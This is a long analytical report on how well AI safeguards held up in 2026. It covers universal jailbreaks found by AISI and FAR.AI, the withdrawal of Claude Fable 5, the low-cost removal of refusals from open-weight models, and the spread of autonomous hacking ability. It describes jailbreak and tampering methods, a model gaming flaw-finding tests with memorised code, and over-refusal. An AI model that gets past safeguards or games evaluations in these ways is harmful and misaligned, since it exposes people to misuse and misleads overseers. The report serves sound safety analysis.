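UK AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they found one in every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

The effort needed to bypass safeguards has risen. In two tests six months apart, UK AISI looked for ways to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems. The first test took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a newly invented attack. A novice would need far longer. Still, seven hours is one working day, and whoever finds a jailbreak can share it with people who could not have found it themselves. In February 2026,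 AISI also reported an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI found little relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It compared models' scores on a hard science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into its defences. Safeguards therefore don't mature by themselves as capabilities grow, and a developer can easily release a much more capable model with safeguards no better than the last one's.

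The results for hacking in 2026 look much like the earlier ones for biology. The Decoder reported that in the spring, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had selected. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the website Penligent's account of the model's system card, AISI still found one in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

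Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did better. Four private testing companies attacked it with more information than ordinary users get, including which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which consider how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocks and how much it damages the model's abilities. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and it added fixes. Those searches could draw on the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' rules, which outsiders can't see. These results are encouraging for a model that OpenAI rates as Critical for hacking, its highest level. But OpenAI set the criteria and reported the results, so I'd hesitate to give them as much weight as a failed attempt by AISI.

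### Protection depends on the company and the request

The seven-hour figure comes from one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers often build a filter for one subject and rely on training the model to refuse harmful requests about the rest. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to defend, since a strict filter inconveniences fewer people.

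Differences between companies are at least as large. In July 2026 the non-profit research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models, and described the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. They estimated that finding one for Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker using their software $58 across all the subjects tested, and $24 for hacking alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the cost was about $278, according to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all the attacks, and the researchers estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more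 than $14,000.

That seems at odds with AISI's success against GPT-5.6 within hours. OpenAI had fixed the attacks AISI reported, which may explain part of the difference. The two groups also tested different kinds of attack. FAR.AI's software mostly recombines known tricks, while AISI's experts can invent new ones and adjust them as they go. The $14,000 figure therefore measures resistance to common attacks, and a skilled attacker might pay much less.

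These results show a bigger problem with the safeguards' coverage than with their strength, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 next. FAR.AI also found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers were already using defences against it. The safeguards existed in time, but two of the four companies hadn't fully implemented them.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

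Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model without finding a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have one within days of the launch, and that Anthropic disputed the claim.

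On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

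Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing new. When it tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but many outside specialists reached it too. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, examined the research and found the bypass easy. She still thought that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk (Kahn, 2026). Moussouris had earlier given technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, and she told CyberScoop that the order was "heavy handed" and "misguided".

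More than 100 security leaders and experts made a similar case in an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. SC Media reported that they argued models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In their view, the bypass had only unlocked secure code review, which defenders need to fix old software before attackers get to it.

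Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The fear had some basis, since an easy bypass three days after launch was some evidence that worse ones existed. But the government needed to check whether the technique unlocked anything that only a Mythos-class model could do, and critics told CyberScoop that nobody had demonstrated this. On the published evidence, recalling the model from every customer was out of proportion to what the bypass had exposed.

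Part of the trouble was that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with its partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily others can obtain the technique. In one worked example, a jailbreak lets a model discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. That jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. On this scale, a jailbreak becomes less serious as other models catch up, and fixing it also brings less benefit.

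On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that, Anthropic says, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would block others. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, soon after the return, some users complained that the model was also refusing basic biology questions.

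The episode is mixed evidence on whether safeguards are ready at release. Thousands of hours of testing did not prevent an easy bypass within three days, though the bypass allowed work that Anthropic had blocked mainly as a precaution. Anthropic could then withdraw the model the same day and restore it with a fix 19 days later. But the withdrawal also deprived defenders of a useful tool, while anyone looking for those particular flaws could still use Kimi K2.7.

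### What cost and repair can buy

Anthropic doesn't promise an unbreakable safeguard, and suspects that no developer can currently build one. It tries to ensure that jailbreaks are either narrow or take a lot of resources to develop, and relies on monitoring to catch those that succeed. UK AISI likewise thinks that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay easy misuse, which gives defenders more time to adapt. Safeguards can therefore be useful even though experts keep breaking them, much as locks and bank security are.

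How long safeguards delay misuse depends on how quickly the provider notices jailbreaks. Suppose a group needs a model's help for three months, each universal jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work, and the provider blocks each one after a week. The group would need about 13 jailbreaks, or 90 hours of work, and would risk a ban each time. That would stop most amateurs but not a well-funded team. If the provider never notices the first jailbreak, the group needs only seven hours of jailbreaking work for the whole three months.

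Fixing a jailbreak therefore helps more against slow harms than fast ones. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a jailbreak that lasts a day is of limited use. A cyberattack can be over much sooner, and a fix the next morning doesn't help a company that has already lost its data. The jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 kept working through long hacking tasks.

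Even if a provider fixes every flaw in its safeguards, they protect only its own service. Fable 5's safeguards restricted account holders' access to Mythos-class hacking from June 2026, but by November the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newer networks, were public. For that kind of attack, Fable 5's filters could have given defenders at most about five months.

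## Can a model that anyone can download keep its safeguards?

No safeguard researchers have tested survives every attack by someone who has a model's weights. The most durable method so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This method suits biology better than hacking, and researchers have shown its durability only on models much smaller than frontier models.

### What a developer gives up

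Filters, account monitoring, bans and repairs run through the developer's service, so they don't apply to downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter with the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) think this is worth doing because it prevents accidents and deters unskilled users (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai). But anyone who doesn't want the filter can leave it off.

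The developer of an open-weight model also can't withdraw a bad release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month.

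### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, which changes how it responds but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, or *fine-tune* it, and a small amount of fine-tuning is often enough to undo the refusals. Companies sometimes weaken the refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for ordinary work.

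In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that agrees to everything but no longer works well is little use to a criminal. The most effective attack on each model pushed its harmfulness score above 0.74. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to tamper with.

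Most people couldn't remove a model's safeguards themselves, but as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can do it once and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. A safeguard on an open-weight model therefore has to resist the most capable person willing to attack it and share the result.

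### Training a model to resist tampering

One response is for the developer to simulate hostile fine-tuning while training the model and adjust the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, called TAR, and presented it as the first to withstand its inventors' own rigorous attacks.

Such methods have held up less well in outside tests. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score of one Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. Before any attack, the protected model scored only 0.18 on the general-knowledge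 test, against about 0.45 for the ordinary version.

This is partly because each defence prepares the model for a narrow set of attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned another defence, Booster, against a deliberately weak attack, and it cut one model's harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version they tried still scored at least 0.82. Such defences may reduce accidental damage, but they offer little protection against someone who is trying to remove them.

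*Unlearning*, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, has a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it, and that very little further training, even on unrelated subjects, can restore the knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Since knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A program first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". If it found at least two, a small AI classifier determined whether the document was discarded. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two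 terms, about 8 per cent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, but about as well as it did on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to this training throughout, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected only after pretraining.

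Still, that attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost, but they think the right training text would be harder to get. The research datasets and tests they borrowed cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A well-funded group could still pay for it and then publish the result.

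A user can also supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding a second defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the dangerous subject, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied summaries at once.

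It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues add that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse assistant on a long project, even with a web browser. They knew of no test of this on large models.

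### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that only a small share of documents contain, such as how to alter a particular virus. It seems to do much less against general tendencies that require no specialised facts, such as writing abusive text.

Hacking depends on some specialised facts, but much of the skill comes from programming in general. To find a security flaw, a model has to follow what a program does and notice where that differs from what its author intended, as programmers do when they fix bugs. A developer could delete articles about famous attacks from the training data, but deleting everything that teaches this skill would leave a model that can't program well, and few customers would want it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging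 defensive work. Moonshot tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it made little difference.

Even in biology, partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such cut, probably because half of a large dataset is still plenty to learn from (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

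### Where the best methods stand

Two results from 2026 improve on filtering whole documents. Both use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, because the models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data and kept the rest of each document. A biography that mentions its subject's medical treatment would lose only those words. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as models got larger. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one did,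 which eases the worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse it.

In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

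| Protection (models of about 1 billion parameters) | Fine-tuning needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, plus suppression | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the attack take about 20 times as long as document filtering alone did. In the smallest models it took only three times as long, so suppression may work even better in larger ones. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the text used in pretraining. The attack undid every method, and on medical exam questions a longer attack erased suppression's advantage over filtering individual words.

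These figures look far worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they come from a different kind of test. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict medical papers as well as a small unfiltered model, a skill that is probably easier to relearn. Careful filtering, perhaps with suppression, is the best method available, but nobody yet knows how long it would hold on a model large enough to be dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) described safeguards built into open-weight models as promising but "early-stage and technically demanding", and that still seems right.

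Some developers already rely on filtering training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) pointed out in October that nobody had tested how well filtering resists tampering in biological models.

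### Testing for the worst case

A developer who can't make safeguards last can still test what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 by training a copy of the model to be harmful. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first removed nearly all of the copy's refusals, then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser, and at hacking, using practice challenges.

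OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that one question in the release decision was whether an attacker could modify the model to reach the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company's safety advisers concluded that the altered copy did not reach it. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the copy scored one point higher than o3, a closed model rated below High, on one test and lower on the others. It also scored lower than o3 on hacking.

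OpenAI also considered whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI hadn't given the other models the same hostile training, so its comparison probably understated what attackers could already get from them.

This was a careful test, and it is good evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. But the test doesn't add safeguards to a model that fails it. gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, and a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would be much less likely to pass a similar hacking test. Tse and colleagues warn that comparing each release with existing open models can make every new model look acceptable, because each is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk keeps growing.

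### Releasing the weights in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, but a developer can also stage a release by type of access. Vetted testers might get the model first, then the public might use it through a hosted service, and finally anyone could download the weights. Z.ai followed this order with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Tse and colleagues recommend restricted or staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with precautions, and no release for those that cross a "red line". They also recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because a developer has to judge an open model by what a skilled attacker could turn it into.

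A developer could let users run part of a model on their own computers and keep the rest on its server. This is slow because the two machines must keep exchanging data, and attackers can reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Encryption could in theory let people use a model without being able to read or change it. Casper and colleagues report that this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, about a hundredth the size of the small models in these experiments. Neither approach makes a safeguard last once the full weights are available.

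### What developers do in practice

Casper and colleagues read the published documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned removing unsafe training data, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering. None mentioned staged release or training for tamper resistance. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no public evidence that the leading developers ran rigorous safety tests. In both cases, developers may have done more than they published.

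GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working exploits and stated no malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so its results show only how easily someone could misuse the model without altering it.

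The non-profit SaferAI got a starker result, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The result may differ from CAISI's because of how the tasks were worded, since a task can be dangerous without sounding malicious. Recent open models also rarely blocked AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

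### The case for publishing weights anyway

Open weights have large benefits, and AISI lists several even though it warns about the risks. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Users can adapt the model to their work, pay only for computing, and keep a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect, and that publishing weights spreads control over AI beyond a few firms and countries. Safety researchers also need weights, because some studies of a model's internal workings can't be done through a provider's account. Most of the research on durable safeguards described here would have been much harder without open models.

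Open models can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks that is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

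Managed access to a closed model would give defenders some of the same help without also giving it to the gang. But defenders would then depend on the provider and its government, as customers of Claude Fable 5 found in June, whereas nobody can remotely switch off a model they have downloaded.

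## Did defenders get enough time before AI hacking ability became public in 2026?

Most defenders did not get enough time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on its own. 143 days later, anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on some of the same tests. A few well-staffed software makers used the time to fix flaws much faster than before. But a fix protects people only once they have installed it, and many of the organisations that run power, water and healthcare joined the effort late.

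### A model for defenders only

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

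Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model instead of putting it on general sale, because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The group included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

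Anthropic said that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI was likely to advance a lot within months. Of the three dates, F was 7 April, and Anthropic, which set F, already expected M to come long after it.

### How the public caught up

The public gained access in steps, and the steps differ in whether a provider's controls applied.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April | Who could use the model |
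|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 | Vetted defenders |
| 9 June | Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5 on sale | 63 | Anyone with an account, with filters on |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 | 70 | Anyone who can rent the hardware |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 100 | Anyone with an account; weights planned by 27 July |
| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 | 129 | Selected security partners |
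| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 143 | Anyone who can rent the hardware |

Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June 2026, only a week after writing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Anyone could then buy access to the model, except during the weeks in June when Anthropic withdrew it. But its filters held back most of its new hacking ability, so the release hardly gave the public mass access to that capability.

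When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but it was worse at them than the best American models. NIST reports that the testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model had to build an attack that could run any code on the target, which amounts to taking it over. Kimi K3 succeeded with none of the flaws, while the best American models succeeded with an average of 20.

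Kimi K3 came closer on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, versus 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models on public sale did so in six or seven. The American models had their safeguards switched off, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. By late July, a model that Moonshot was about to give away could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself, but it couldn't yet turn a browser flaw into a complete attack.

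Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing its weights, warning that the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release them immediately. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it. The reporters Baptista and Chen noted that Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing. They quoted an AI governance researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed a model's weights on safety grounds.

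Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, a German article on the release, notes that the model's documentation says it was built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from later training. Axios reports that this training included practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, the test that uses the V8 flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a well-funded group with similar practice tasks could in principle have started on the same improvement then, whatever Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

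Few people could run GLM-5.3 at home. The full model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, and even the most heavily compressed version, which works noticeably worse, needs 217. Cornelißen calculates that a desktop computer costing just over €10,000 could barely load a moderately compressed version. The 143-day buffer therefore measures the time until people could run the model on rented hardware.

Cornelißen also argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford such hardware could already have paid $20 for an account with a closed model. But only the account comes with a provider's controls, as Cornelißen acknowledges. Attackers can also rent the hardware by the hour instead of buying it.

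### How close was GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview?

The buffer ended on 28 August only if GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, the model announced in April. Anthropic's own security researchers thought it came close, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In their ExploitBench results, which the technology blogger Jeroen Vonk discusses in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7 per cent), a difference small enough to be chance.

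The researchers also set 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Four successes are too few to rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, but they show that it could sometimes take full control of a program, which its predecessor failed to do in all 100 tasks.

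Even success rates of 4 or 12 per cent matter, because an attacker can try again and needs only one attack to work. In a separate trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

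CAISI's assessment of 17 September sounds less alarming. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but found it clearly weaker than the best American models. On two tests of exploit-building, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 per cent against 100 for the best American result (ExploitBench), and 9.4 against 44.4 (ExploitGym).

The same model got 12 per cent from Anthropic and 61 per cent from CAISI on the same test because the two counted differently. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and included every attempt. CAISI gave credit for partial progress, such as making the browser crash in the right place, and kept the best of three attempts at each flaw. With partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent in July without completing a single exploit.

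Keeping the best of three attempts also raises the score. If a model had a 12 per cent chance of completing an exploit on each try, its chance of at least one success in three would be

1 − (1 − 0.12)³ ≈ 0.32

In practice the rise would be smaller, because some flaws are much easier than others and a model tends to keep succeeding or failing on the same ones. Even so, scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

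Anthropic and CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, announced in April, while CAISI used the best American models it had tested by September. The frontier advanced in between, so GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview and still trail the models CAISI used. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on a combined measure. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview was announced, so the two assessments agree quite well.

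Epoch AI estimates the lag at six to seven months. If that is right, GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the best closed models of early 2026, and so somewhat weaker overall than Mythos Preview. The buffer could then plausibly have lasted until November at the latest, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model roughly matched an Anthropic model newer than Mythos Preview on AISI's networks. Defenders therefore had between 143 days and a little under eight months, depending on which tests one trusts.

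The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that were closer to a real attack. They were based partly on real incidents, and the model had to choose a way in, move between machines and recover when an approach failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three scenarios at least once each and refused none. Irregular had never seen an open-weight model do better. It had first seen closed models make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so parts of this capability had existed for at least eight months by the time anyone could download them.

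In another test, Irregular found a reason to distrust high scores for finding flaws. Its researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model had used code memorised from training. Memorised code makes a planted flaw easier to spot, but it wouldn't help an attacker find a flaw that was there from the start. Z.ai's figures put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and memorised code could explain part of such a score. Irregular saw closed models use memorised code too, so the problem probably affects all the models.

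These comparisons assume that Mythos Preview's level of ability is the one that matters. Saxe disagrees in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Criminals who break into networks rarely get stuck on one difficult step, such as building a browser exploit. They have many moderately difficult jobs to do, and Saxe expects them to manage teams of AI agents that do most of this work on private hardware. GLM-5.2 may have been good enough for that. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released in February, so the buffer at this lower level lasted only about four months and ended on 16 June. By then the first Glasswing partners had had ten weeks to prepare.

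### What were GLM-5.3's safeguards worth?

Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Z.ai, however, said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The company also promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

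The two accounts are consistent, because the trained refusals are the only safeguards that come with the downloaded weights. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned down over 90 per cent of plainly harmful requests when the refusals were left in place. But simple techniques got past the refusals 64 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

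Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove most of the model's refusals, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused only 2 to 12 per cent of harmful requests and answered science questions as well as before. Most attackers wouldn't need to spend that money, because other people had posted modified copies online within days of the release.

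Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Vonk points out that Anthropic doesn't publish its own weights, that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and that Anthropic's analysis ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. Vonk adds that a concern can be both sincere and convenient. This interest is probably a reason to be wary of Anthropic's wording and of which comparisons it published. The measurements are easier to trust because anyone with the weights can repeat them. Irregular, a separate company, got no refusals.

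The benefit of Z.ai's two-week wait is harder to judge, and Cornelißen thinks outsiders can't judge it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the result as temporary guardrails, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The wait gave vetted partners a chance to use the model before attackers had it. But most organisations need much more than two weeks to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, and the safeguards that Z.ai strengthened in that time didn't last once people could download the model. Z.ai set a useful precedent by delaying a release over hacking ability, though the delay added only about a tenth to the time that defenders had already had.

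### Had defenders fixed the flaws by then?

By 2 June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic didn't say how many had been fixed, but it did say that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work. Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the software's maintainers without alerting attackers, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and get it onto users' machines. AI can help with several of these steps, and many partners were using Mythos Preview to write repairs, but volunteers who maintain small programs still have to read every report.

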